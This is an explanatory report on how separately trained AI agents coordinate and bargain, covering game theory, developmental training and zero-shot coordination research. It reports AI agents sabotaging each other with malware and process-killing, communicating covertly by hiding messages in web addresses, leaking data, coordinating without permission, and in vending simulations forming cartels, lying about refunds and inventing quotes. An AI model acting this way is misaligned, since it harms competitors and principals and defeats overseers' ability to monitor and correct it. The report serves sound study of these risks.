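# How individually trained AI agents coordinate and bargain in large groups, and whether their alignment carries over

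## The question and the basic terms

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by acting, observing the result and acting again, with little human direction. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants. Developers train these models to help the person giving instructions and to avoid doing harm. Agents encounter other agents in shared software projects, in markets and on platforms where each acts for a different person or company. Researchers study how separately trained agents coordinate and bargain, and whether agents that behave well individually also behave well as a group.

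*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes an experiment in which copies of the same model sabotaged each other. The researchers started three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and told each to move the same piece of server software from Python to a different programming language. No copy knew at the start that the others existed. The researchers observed each run for four hours and did 120 runs for each model they tested. With every model, the copies soon took one another for saboteurs and responded with sabotage. They disabled each other's user accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

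The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended when one agent shut the others out or never settled. The three instructions could not all succeed, whatever the agents did, but nobody had asked for malware on the server. Testing a single copy alone would have shown none of this, because it would have had no one to fight. The experiment was a laboratory set-up, though Anthropic says that behaviour seen in real deployments inspired it.

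Few organisations connected agents on purpose in mid-2026, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government based on consultations with companies in several industries. The main exception was programming, where one agent starts several helpers and gives each one part of the job. Agents did run into each other by accident, however, when they worked for different employees on the same documents, calendars or code, and consumers' own agents had begun to turn up as "users" of company services. Nobody designs those encounters, so they resemble the fight over the server more than a well-run team. Reid and colleagues expect many more of them.

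Most safety testing examines a single agent. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, note that developers evaluate traits such as honesty and the refusal of harmful requests with one agent facing one user. Their experiments suggest that such tests predict the safety of teams poorly. Of the five models they compared, Anthropic's Mythos Preview lost the most safety on one task when moved from working alone to working in a team, and the least on another. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 standard tests of agent safety published between April 2023 and March 2026. Nine of the 40 treat interaction between agents as the main source of problems, and all nine run in closed test environments with a restricted set of tools. Several of the nine also plant a compromised or hostile agent in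 the group. These tests are reasonable, but they provide little evidence about groups in which nobody has tampered with any agent.

### Agents, principals and two senses of alignment

Reid and colleagues define a language-model agent as the model plus the surrounding software that lets it plan, act and observe in a loop. They count each running instance, with its own working memory of the task, as a separate agent, so one model can run as a thousand agents. This report also covers agents from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. An agent of either kind is individually trained if its training did not include the particular agents it later deals with.

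A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts. The idea becomes harder to apply when agents make deals with each other. In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the three copies ended their fight with a tournament, which the language that gave the fastest application would win. The two losers then handed over the code and gave up on what their own users had told them to do. This was peaceful and arguably sensible, but the agents reached the settlement among themselves.

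A society of agents is a lasting population of agents that affect one another and have no single controller. This excludes short-lived groups, such as three copies of an agent that fight for an afternoon, and teams of agents that one company sets up and can switch off. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much common governance binds the agents, from a single organisation in charge of everything, through shared platforms with agreed rules, to the open internet, which has no central authority. Societies of agents belong towards the open end of that range, where experiments are hardest to run.

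Individual alignment means that an agent, tested alone, acts as its developers' standard of good conduct requires. Collective alignment means that the joint behaviour of a group, and the results of that behaviour, meet the same standard. On these definitions, an agent that passes every solo test but sabotages its neighbours in a group still counts as individually aligned. It would also be fair to say that such an agent was never aligned and that the tests missed the fault. But if "aligned" has to mean "behaves well in every possible group", nobody can establish that an agent is aligned without already knowing how it behaves in groups, and the question of whether individual alignment carries over to groups is settled by definition.

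Researchers also judge group conduct by different standards. Srinivasan and colleagues measure how far a team's choices depart from those of a single agent running on the same model. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) uses "collective misalignment" in a narrower sense, for a population of agents choosing between two opinions. The population counts as misaligned when pressure from an existing majority pulls it away from the opinion it would have reached from an even start. A group can meet either standard and still fall short of the developers' standard, because a lone agent can choose badly and the opinion a population reaches from an even start may be the worse of the two.

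### Copies, strangers and training partners

Discussions of this subject tend to mix up three kinds of population: many copies of one model, models trained separately by different developers or in different training runs, and agents that learned together.

Copies of the same model share everything they learned in training. According to Anthropic, agents differ only in their context, supporting software and underlying model, and when these match, so does much of their behaviour. In one of the company's experiments, 30 agents running the same model set out to build a game together, and 18 of them created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Copies usually still count as individually trained agents, because nobody trained them on one another, but they are an unusual case. Their similarity gives them an advantage over unrelated agents when they need to make the same choice, but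 it is a disadvantage when they need to make different ones.

Separately trained models are a better stand-in for agents from different developers than copies of one model are. *Emergence World* (2026), a platform for long simulations, ran five parallel worlds of ten agents each, with the same roles, rules and starting conditions. In four of the worlds, a different model drove all ten agents, and the fifth world mixed the four models.

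Separate training need not produce different behaviour, though. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes tests in which researchers combined models from different families to write and check code, assess job candidates and review scientific papers. For the code, they tried all six ways of assigning two of three models as writer and reviewer. The models in the mixed groups still shared blind spots. The tests covered only three tasks, and a shared blind spot in code review does not imply a shared idea of a fair price, but the results are a reason not to assume that models from different families behave independently.

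In multi-agent reinforcement learning, by contrast, several agents learn together in one environment, each adjusting to the others. Their behaviour becomes specific to those partners, so an agent's success with them is weak evidence of how well it would work with a new one.

*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) observes that most studies of agents' social behaviour run every agent on the same base model. The agents in the fight over the server shared a base model, as did those in the teams of Srinivasan and colleagues. Using one model holds a variable fixed, but it means that much of the evidence concerns a population that no open market of agents would resemble.

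The gap is even wider for developmental training, which teaches an agent values and skills together, in stages, through experience and social contact. The agents in a group could each be trained separately this way, or they could all be copies of one trained agent. Nobody appears to have trained many agents this way and then put them together. The available evidence comes from language models and reinforcement-learning agents trained in other ways.

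### Payoffs, equilibrium and two small games

Game theory describes situations in which each agent's result depends on what the others do. A game consists of the players, the actions open to them, and a payoff for each player in each outcome. A payoff is a number that ranks outcomes by what the player is trying to bring about, such as money, a user's convenience or the good of humanity. In reinforcement learning, the payoff is the reward. A language model has no such number that an experimenter can read off, so the experimenter usually assigns points and instructs the agent to pursue them, but these points are not quite the same as the agent's own payoffs.

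A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. For two players with payoffs u₁ and u₂, the pair of choices (a, b) is an equilibrium if u₁(a, b) ≥ u₁(a′, b) for every alternative a′ open to player 1, and u₂(a, b) ≥ u₂(a, b′) for every alternative b′ open to player 2. An equilibrium is stable once players reach it, but they may never reach it, and the outcome may be bad for all of them.

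Two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each must choose a side. If both keep left or both keep right, each gets 1; if they choose differently, each gets 0. This is a coordination game. "Both left" is an equilibrium because a driver who alone switched to the right would drop from 1 to 0, and "both right" is an equilibrium for the same reason. There is also a third, worse equilibrium, in which both toss a coin and block each other half the time. The payoffs don't favour left over right, so something outside the game has to settle the choice, such as a law, a habit or the memory of what happened last time. Two drivers who grew up in countries with different driving habits can therefore collide even if both are careful, considerate and perfectly rational.

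The prisoner's dilemma leads to a bad outcome for a different reason. Agents A and B each choose to cooperate or defect, and the table lists A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A should therefore defect whatever B does. The same reasoning holds for B, so both defect and get 1 each, when both could have had 3. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, because in every other outcome at least one agent could do better by switching to defection. An agent would go from 3 to 5 if both had been cooperating, and from 0 to 1 if it had been the only one cooperating. If the agents took turns exploiting each other, each would average 2.5 a round, which is still less than the 3 they would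 get from steady cooperation.

Something similar happened when Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. Each agent could improve its own chances by polling the system more often, and with no other way to coordinate, the agents were soon polling it 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. The comparison is loose because Anthropic does not give a payoff table for this case.

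The driving game is a common-payoff game, in which both players receive the same payoff in every outcome, so their interests never conflict. The prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive game, in which interests partly overlap (both agents prefer 3, 3 to 1, 1) and partly conflict. The fight over the server was also mixed-motive, since each copy had its own language to promote but all of them had reason to avoid a server that nobody could use. Games of pure conflict, such as chess, leave no room for cooperation.

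Whether good agents would fall into the prisoner's dilemma depends on what their goodness consists of. Suppose the payoffs in the table go to two principals, and each agent is perfectly loyal to its own. Both agents then defect, and each principal gets 1 instead of the 3 they would each get if both agents cooperated. Now suppose each agent also gives the other principal's payoff a fraction w of the weight it gives its own principal's. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better if w is above two thirds. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so cooperating is better if w is above one quarter. If w is between those two values, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other, so unless the agents randomize, the stable outcomes have one principal taking advantage of the other. A little consideration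 for the other principal is therefore not enough, and developers would have to decide how much of it a paying customer should tolerate.

At w = 1 both agents rank the outcomes by total payoff, so the mixed-motive game becomes a common-payoff game. This removes the temptation to defect, but it doesn't help the two drivers coordinate, because they already wanted the same thing. The software teams studied by Srinivasan and colleagues also worked towards shared goals, with no hostile roles, and still did worse on safety than a single agent in most of the tests. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) accordingly lists miscoordination as a kind of failure separate from conflict and collusion.

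The first question is how agents trained separately would deal with one another when they have to agree on which side of the road to drive on, or split a gain that each would divide differently. The second is whether a group of agents will behave well if each one behaves well when tested alone.

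## What developmental training is, and what it teaches an agent about its peers

How an agent acts toward a stranger depends partly on what it learned in training to expect from others. Developmental training would teach an agent knowledge and values together, roughly as people raise a child, whereas developers of current models teach knowledge first and values afterwards.

The idea predates the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing suggested that engineers build a machine that resembles a child's mind and then educate it, rather than try to program an adult mind. He divided the work into the child program and its education, and he expected to improve the program by trial and error, much as evolution does. He proposed teaching the machine partly through rewards and punishments and partly through instructions in a symbolic language. Turing had one pupil and its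 teacher in mind, and he mentioned other children only in an aside, where he worried that they would make fun of the machine if it went to school.

Turing had little to say about how children learn from the people around them. Developmental psychologists have since studied this extensively, and in *The SocialAI School*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) set out to bring that work into AI. They want artificial agents to acquire abilities such as joint attention (attending to the same thing as somebody else, with both aware of it), taking another's perspective and learning from others. They draw on Michael Tomasello and Jerome Bruner, who both stressed how much a child's culture contributes to its intelligence. They also borrow Bruner's ideas of "formats", repeated routines such as peekaboo in which a child gradually takes over more of the game, and "scaffolding", the help that an adult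 gives at first and later withdraws.

### Values added late and values taught early

A developer builds a model like ChatGPT or Claude in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer turns this text predictor into an assistant and reinforces the behaviour it wants. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model went through substantial post-training after pretraining, intended to bring the assistant's behaviour into line with the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution.

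Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, argue that developers arrived at this order by circumstance, not for good reasons. Early models were so weak that developers worked on capability first, and when alignment became urgent they patched the models they already had. They think this adds values only superficially to a system that formed without them. As evidence they cite jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules, and cases where further training for an innocent purpose accidentally made a model behave worse.

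This evidence shows that values added late can be lost, but not that values taught early would last. Aydin and colleagues say that a model already picks up whatever values happen to be implicit in its pretraining text. They want developers to choose those values, and they suggest four changes to the training text to do this.

The first change is to present everything from the point of view of one continuing "I". Instead of the bare text of *Moby Dick* that a model reads today, a raised model would read that "I" am reading *Moby Dick* today, followed by the novel. They argue that ordinary pretraining produces a mixture of all the authors in the text, any of whom the model can imitate when prompted, and that a stable "I" would give it a default role to return to. Because the model would have acquired all its knowledge and its values through the "I", they also expect it to have more difficulty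 using the knowledge against the values.

They do not discuss what happens when many copies of this "I" share the same remembered childhood. An agent brought up as the single centre of its own experience would then have to work with others that have an identical past, and nothing in the proposed text prepares it for that.

The training text would also present knowledge as something the "I" experiences. At its simplest, this means adding a sentence about picking up a textbook before the textbook begins. In richer versions, the "I" learns forestry from a kind grandfather, who explains sustainable methods and talks about stewardship. The text would include bad conduct too, but along with its consequences. In one sample passage, the "I" reads the biography of a scientist who falsified data, and reflects on how one lie required more lies and damaged public trust in research.

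A third change Aydin and colleagues propose is to rewrite training text as scripted dialogues in which the "I" speaks as a student, a peer or a family member. They argue that people acquire empathy, trust and reciprocity mostly by taking part in social life, and a model in pretraining reads millions of conversations without taking part in any. The model would still only predict text. They don't propose training it in live conversation from the start, because it has to learn basic language first.

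Finally, developers would put the training material in a deliberate order. They usually shuffle pretraining text at random, which is convenient and has statistical benefits for learning. A raised model would train first on simple definitions of honesty, then on historical cases of corruption and their consequences, and only later on hard ethical dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law.

Rewriting that much text by hand is impossible, so Aydin and colleagues would have an existing language model do it, even though they call the values of such models superficial. They argue that these models behave well when nobody is attacking them, and that nobody would attack one while it rewrites textbooks. This addresses jailbreaks, but not the possibility that the rewriting model's values are slightly wrong in a way nobody has noticed. The new model would learn the error along with everything else, and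 the method is designed to make such lessons hard to remove. This is a further problem for a society of agents, because if several developers used the same rewriting model, their agents would share its flaws even though they were trained separately.

The proposal's supporters acknowledge that it has drawbacks. Developers would have to settle on a set of values at the start, although the text might convey them without a formal list, the way children pick up unstated rules. Customers who want a neutral base model to adapt might not want one with firm values. Aydin and colleagues also accept that early values may not be enough on their own, and could end up as one more layer of protection alongside post-training.

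### What the experiments have tested

Aydin and colleagues offer their ideas as suggestions and report no experiment. They cite one earlier study as encouraging, Korbak and colleagues' *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). Korbak's team automatically scored pretraining text for undesirable content, such as toxic language or personal details, put a "good" or "bad" label in front of it, and trained small models on the result. When prompted with the "good" label, these models produced far less undesirable text than ordinary models. Teaching the preference during pretraining also worked better than correcting a model after ordinary pretraining.

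Tice and colleagues came closer to the question of values in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text with varying amounts of discussion about how AI systems behave. Adding many artificial documents in which AIs behave well cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened the effect but did not erase it.

So there is decent evidence that what a model reads early affects what it does later. There is much less evidence for the more distinctive parts of model raising. The two experiments used labels in front of passages and documents about well-behaved AIs, but neither varied the first-person framing or taught ethics in graded steps. Both also tested a single model on prompts, so they don't show how it would treat another agent with different goals.

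### Carers and equals

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik defends the comparison with children. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, she argues that parents have always faced a version of the alignment problem, because they raise autonomous beings who should share their values but can also change or reject them. Carers pass on what earlier generations learned. They also give children a protected setting in which to experiment, because each generation faces slightly different circumstances and has to invent some of its own goals and norms.

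Aydin and colleagues hope for a model that could not function without its built-in values, whereas the children Gopnik describes may end up disagreeing with their parents. Either approach would cause trouble among other agents. Two agents with fixed, conflicting ideas of a fair price may never make a deal, while agents that readily revise their values may be persuaded out of them by whoever they meet. An agent should switch to driving on the right if everyone else does, but it should keep its objection to planting malware even if everyone else is planting it. Developmental training would therefore have to teach an agent which values are open to revision, something human parents don't reliably teach their children.

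A bigger difficulty is that agents acting for different principals don't have the kind of relationship Gopnik calls care. Care is one-sided, as when a father looking after an infant extends his own interests to include the child's, without bargaining or expecting repayment. Gopnik contrasts this with the social contract, the idea behind much political and economic theory, in which independent agents trade off their interests for mutual benefit. She thinks theorists have paid too much attention to contracts and too little to care, and she may well be right about people. But these agents are in the contract situation, because each is about as strong as the other, has its own client to serve, and hasn't been asked to look after the other.

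A sample dialogue in Aydin and colleagues' paper shows what could go wrong. A grandfather tells the "I", "If you're kind to others, they'll be kind to you," and the "I" agrees. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs in the earlier table, a loving carer cooperates whatever the child does, so a kind child gets 3 every time and the saying looks true. An equal with a different principal may defect, and then the kind agent gets 0. An agent that learned the saying as a forecast has a reason to stop being kind whenever it meets a defector, while one that learned kindness as an unconditional duty will keep getting 0 against defectors, and its principal will bear the loss. Even with the carer, the child could have got 5 by defecting, so the carer's example isn't good evidence that kindness brings a higher payoff.

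Models with ordinary training already show a related weakness. Anthropic tested whether its models notice when a source is lying. A "listener" agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. It relied on partly overlapping reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable, but it could have worked this out because the lies eventually contradicted the honest reports. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

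Anthropic attributes this to models having little experience of being exploited, since most applications ask them to comply with a user's instructions. The explanation is plausible, but newer models did better on this test, and the experiment cannot separate a lack of experience from a lack of ability. The company also observes that agents work together well when they can treat each other as tools, with clear requests and replies, but struggle when they have to treat each other as lasting peers with goals of their own.

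Supporters of model raising can reasonably reply that an upbringing can include peers. Children learn a good deal from siblings and classmates. The psychologist Jean Piaget, who watched Swiss children play marbles in the early 1930s, thought that they learned fairness more from settling the rules among equals than from obeying adults. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence (2024)* goes much further and argues that intelligence itself grows in populations, where agents compete, learn from each other and build up a shared culture. On that view, raising an agent alone would be a strange way to make it social. Kovač and colleagues note that AI researchers who study social agents mostly look at how culture emerges among many agents, often without much grounding in developmental psychology.

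Aydin and colleagues include peers among the people the "I" talks to, but scripted peers are a poor substitute for real ones. The script is finished before training begins, so nothing the model does can change what the peer says next. The same teacher model would probably write both parts, so both would reflect the same sense of fairness, which would also determine how any quarrel ends. A model can learn from such scenes what a good compromise sounds like, but not what to do when the other side rejects it, or accepts it and then cheats.

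To learn that, an agent has to act among other agents and experience the consequences, which requires reinforcement learning alongside them. Developers already do some of this, though their aim is to make more useful products rather than to guide the agent's development. Their experience suggests that the agents a model trains with strongly affect how it later treats others, and that this effect can be unwelcome.

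### Training under an orchestrator

Developers now train models to work in teams in which one agent, the orchestrator, hands out parts of a job to subagents.

OpenAI investigated the effects of such training after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI trains its leading models to communicate through a collaboration tool, which lets a model start a few subagents, delegate tasks to them and exchange information. When investigators reviewed the models' written reasoning from training, they found rare cases in which agents had communicated by other means, even when the tool was switched off.

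The habit seems to have begun innocently, with agents leaving notes in shared infrastructure as memory aids or to test the system. Other agents found the notes, inferred that other agents were present and started using the same places to collaborate. OpenAI gives an invented example in which an agent hides a message in a web address to share its answer to question 12 and ask for the answer to question 19. Training then reinforced this conduct. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but more serious cases, such as passing on data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

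OpenAI believes that the models generalised from the collaboration tool. In its view, working with other agents had helped the models where the company allowed it, so they tried it where the company had not. This is the company's own interpretation of old records, and its models caused the trouble. A firmer test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the tool and one without, and compare them. Still, OpenAI has access to training records that outsiders cannot see.

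Developmental training may also make agents defer to one another. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) says that OpenAI believes subagent training did much to make its agents defer to other agents. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains how this could happen. A subagent is rewarded when its team succeeds, so it has to accept new assignments from the orchestrator and adopt methods that other subagents have found to work. A subagent that ignored instructions or refused to copy a good method would usually be less useful, so training would weaken those tendencies. If nearly all of a model's contact with other models is of this kind, it may keep complying with them and copying them even when they have no authority over it.

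Redwood's argument covers what the reward favours but not how strong the effect is. It fits the worry about carers fairly well. An orchestrator directs the subagent and shares its goal, so following its lead is nearly always right. The subagent therefore learns to trust, as a child does, but doesn't learn that some people should not be followed.

Instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission, though less seriously, during security tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic probably uses similar subagent training, but Anderson knows of no confirmation. Anderson thinks it matters a good deal whether subagent training is the right explanation. If it accounts for most of the behaviour, developers can find the cause and change it. It would be more worrying if models learned to seek out allies simply from learning to do difficult tasks, which every developer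 wants its models to learn.

### Training against rivals

An agent that trusts everyone is easy to exploit, so a developer may want to make it more guarded. Anthropic tried this and saw the results in a simulated vending-machine business.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which an agent manages a vending machine and tries to end up with as much money as possible. The agent orders stock, haggles with suppliers, sets prices and handles refunds. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines and can message and trade with each other. Customers nearly always buy from the cheapest machine.

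Several Claude models did well at this by acting unethically. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds, and used their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Anderson says Anthropic traced this conduct to training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic left both kinds of training out of Opus 4.8, and according to Anderson the bad behaviour disappeared.

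Andon Labs found no sign in Opus 4.8 of the earlier deception or power-seeking, but the model still fixed prices, though less often. In one run, after reasoning about whether it might be reported for collusion and concluding that the simulation allowed collusion, it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also frequently threatened competitors with a price war if they did not stick to the agreed prices.

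When Opus 4.8 refused to collude, it seemed to be worried about a penalty. The older Sonnet 4.5 more often said it refused because collusion was wrong. Supporters of model raising would say this is the difference they care about, between a rule an agent follows to stay out of trouble and a value it holds. But Sonnet 4.5 was not raised from the first token either, so ordinary training can produce an agent that gives ethical reasons. A model's stated reasons are also imperfect evidence of why it acts, especially here, because Opus 4.8 was often aware that it was in a simulation.

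Opus 4.8, the gentler model, was also worse at running the business. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". Opus 4.7 negotiated prices about half as high as those Opus 4.8 accepted. Anthropic may have removed the model's defences along with its bad behaviour. The company found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic settings, including resistance to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. It adds that its safeguards close the gap in practice. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, thinks the missing training is the likely cause.

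Some of the poor performance had nothing to do with trust, though. Opus 4.8 left its machine mostly empty for long periods and rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run. Andon Labs suspects a memory problem. At its highest reasoning setting, the model used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it filled its working memory faster and had to compress its notes more than twice as often. At a lower setting it did much better, but still worse than Opus 4.7. A forgetful agent is easier to cheat, so the memory problem may also explain some of the losses to scams. The two models' training also differs in more than one way, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each difference.

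Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5, a later Claude model, returned to the earlier tactics. It invented a cheaper competing quote to pressure a supplier, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could control the rival's prices. Against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena, it was the only model to start a price-fixing scheme. In another of Andon Labs' business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that Opus 5 had set a record on Vending-Bench while making up supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds.

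Either training much like what Anthropic removed has come back, or this conduct has other sources. A general drive to score well on difficult tasks is an obvious candidate. Either way, the claim that the misconduct stopped when Anthropic removed the training is only partly true, and only for one model.

Anderson predicts that agents will behave more harshly if developers scale up competitive training. He also thinks that an agent trained to resist interference from other agents may hold more firmly to its current goal, which could make it harder for its own developers to correct. He worries as well about training in which several agents share a task but each is rewarded for its own apparent contribution, an incentive also found in human offices. Agents might then take credit for others' work, do less than their share or hide their own work so that nobody can steal it.

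### Training with a mixture of partners

An agent works with teammates in subagent training and against rivals in competitive training. Outside training it will meet both, often without knowing which is which. An obvious remedy is to vary its partners during training.

McKee and colleagues tried this with reinforcement-learning agents in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They gave each agent a social preference, expressed as an angle. Suppose an agent receives a reward r, and the others receive s on average. The ratio s/r is the tangent of an angle θ, so θ is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it does exactly as well as the others, and close to 90° if nearly everything goes to them. Each agent has a preferred angle θ*, and in place of the plain reward r it learns to maximise

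U = r − k·|θ* − θ|,

where k sets how much the preference counts. An agent with θ* = 0° dislikes sharing. One with θ* = 45° gives up some reward to keep things even.

The researchers trained populations of agents in two games where the agents' interests partly conflicted. In some populations every agent had the same preferred angle, and in others the angles differed. Agents from the mixed populations tended to develop more general and more successful behavior. This is likely because an agent whose partners all share its preferred angle can get by with a narrow routine, while one that meets both generous and selfish partners has to respond to what each partner does.

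This result is modest, but it is about the most encouraging there is for raising agents among peers. The agents were small and played simple games without language. The experimenters set the agents' preferences through a formula in the reward and did not train them in stages. The agents also varied only in how much they cared about others' rewards, whereas strangers can differ in ways unrelated to generosity, such as the conventions they follow. A population could range from very generous to very selfish agents who all follow the same convention, such as driving on the left.

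## Conventions between agents trained apart

The two drivers on the narrow road could not work out which side to take from good will alone, but they could have with a convention. A convention is one of several equally workable ways of acting, and each person who follows it benefits because the others do too. The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known analysis of the idea in *Convention* (1969). Roughly, he called a regularity in a group's behaviour a convention if nearly everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as they do, and if some other regularity could have served in its place. By this definition, driving on the left is a convention but refusing to plant malware is not.

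Strangers can sometimes coordinate even when they have no convention to follow. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had made no arrangement and could not get in touch. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such an option a focal point. It stands out, so each person expects the other to choose it. A focal point only works among people to whom the same option stands out. Schelling's respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains arrive at Grand Central, and a group of tourists might have picked the Empire State Building.

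### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, asked how agents with no shared background could coordinate. In their lever game, two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9, but only if both players pull the same one. The nine 1-point levers have no labels, so nothing distinguishes one from another.

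Developers usually train agents for cooperative games through self-play, in which one learning program controls both players and improves them together. In the lever game, self-play settles at random on one of the nine 1-point levers, and the agent scores 1 with its training partner. Agents from separate training runs may settle on different levers, so researchers test for this problem by pairing them, a method called cross-play. These pairs match one time in nine, for an average score of about 0.11. They would score 0.9 every time if both chose the 0.9-point lever, but agents learn to avoid it in self-play because it earns fewer points there.

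Hu and colleagues use the term zero-shot coordination for the task of doing well with a new partner without practising together first. Their method, other-play, uses the symmetries of a game, which are relabellings that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, any shuffling of the nine 1-point levers is a symmetry. Other-play gives the partner the same strategy as the agent but randomly shuffles these levers for the partner in each round of training, so when both try to pull "lever 3", the partner may pull lever 7. Self-play looks for strategies that maximise J(π₁, π₂), the expected score when π₁ and π₂ play together, while other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all the symmetries φ.

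Suppose a strategy pulls some 1-point lever with probability q and the 0.9 lever the rest of the time. Both players go for a 1-point lever with probability q², and because of the shuffling they match only one time in nine. Both go for the odd lever with probability (1 − q)². The expected score is therefore

q²/9 + 0.9(1 − q)².

This is about 0.11 when q = 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 when q = 0. Shuffling never moves the odd lever, because no other lever is like it, so each agent can find it without consulting the other.

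The designers of both agents still have to agree to use other-play. But that one agreement about how to train replaces a separate agreement for every game, which helps a lot if nobody knows in advance which games the agents will face. The designers also have to know the game's symmetries. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that other-play is not always the best rule to agree on, because several incompatible strategies can tie for the best other-play score, and separately trained agents may then choose different ones.

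### Self-play and cross-play in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues also tested their method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The players try to lay down cards of each colour in ascending order, for a maximum of 25 points. They learn about their own cards mainly from a limited number of hints about colour or rank, so good partners develop conventions that give each hint extra meaning.

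The researchers started with the strongest self-play method of the time. They then added other-play, trained the agent to predict whether its own cards were playable, or did both. They trained twelve agents with each method, varying the neural network and the random starting point, and measured their average scores.

| Training method | With training partner | With a partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
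| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Self-play scores did not distinguish these agents. In cross-play, the plain self-play agents misread each other badly. One used a hint about a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-play shuffles the colours, which makes a code tied to one colour useless, but other private codes can remain. One agent learned to use any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

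Card prediction alone helped more than other-play alone. Hu and colleagues think card prediction encourages agents to act on what they know about the cards, which leaves less room for private codes. They also had 20 members of a board-game club play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. The club members averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The test was small, but it suggests that the training also helps agents play with partners who weren't trained the same way.

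All of these artificial partners came from one research team's code, whereas real developers would each write their own. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked whether this matters. They used other-play to train agents in a cooperative game called Yokai, with 22 versions of the program that differed in details such as the network and the learning schedule. They dropped the 11 versions that played too poorly even with their training partners. Agents from the other 11 scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from a different one, so small engineering differences did no visible harm in this game. But the same team wrote all the versions and every agent used other-play, so the experiment didn't test how agents would cope with partners whose developers chose another method.

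### Language models with unfamiliar partners

Language models learn from much of the same text, which might give them the focal points that the lever-pulling agents lacked. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) tested models in nine small games and told them to aim for a high score with unfamiliar partners.

In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal by turning on a light, which uses no points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Either player can also quit for a reward of 1 point or less. The two can earn 10 every time if they share a code for the light. But if each has picked a code at random, guessing from the light earns 0 on average, so removing the wall is better because it guarantees them 5.

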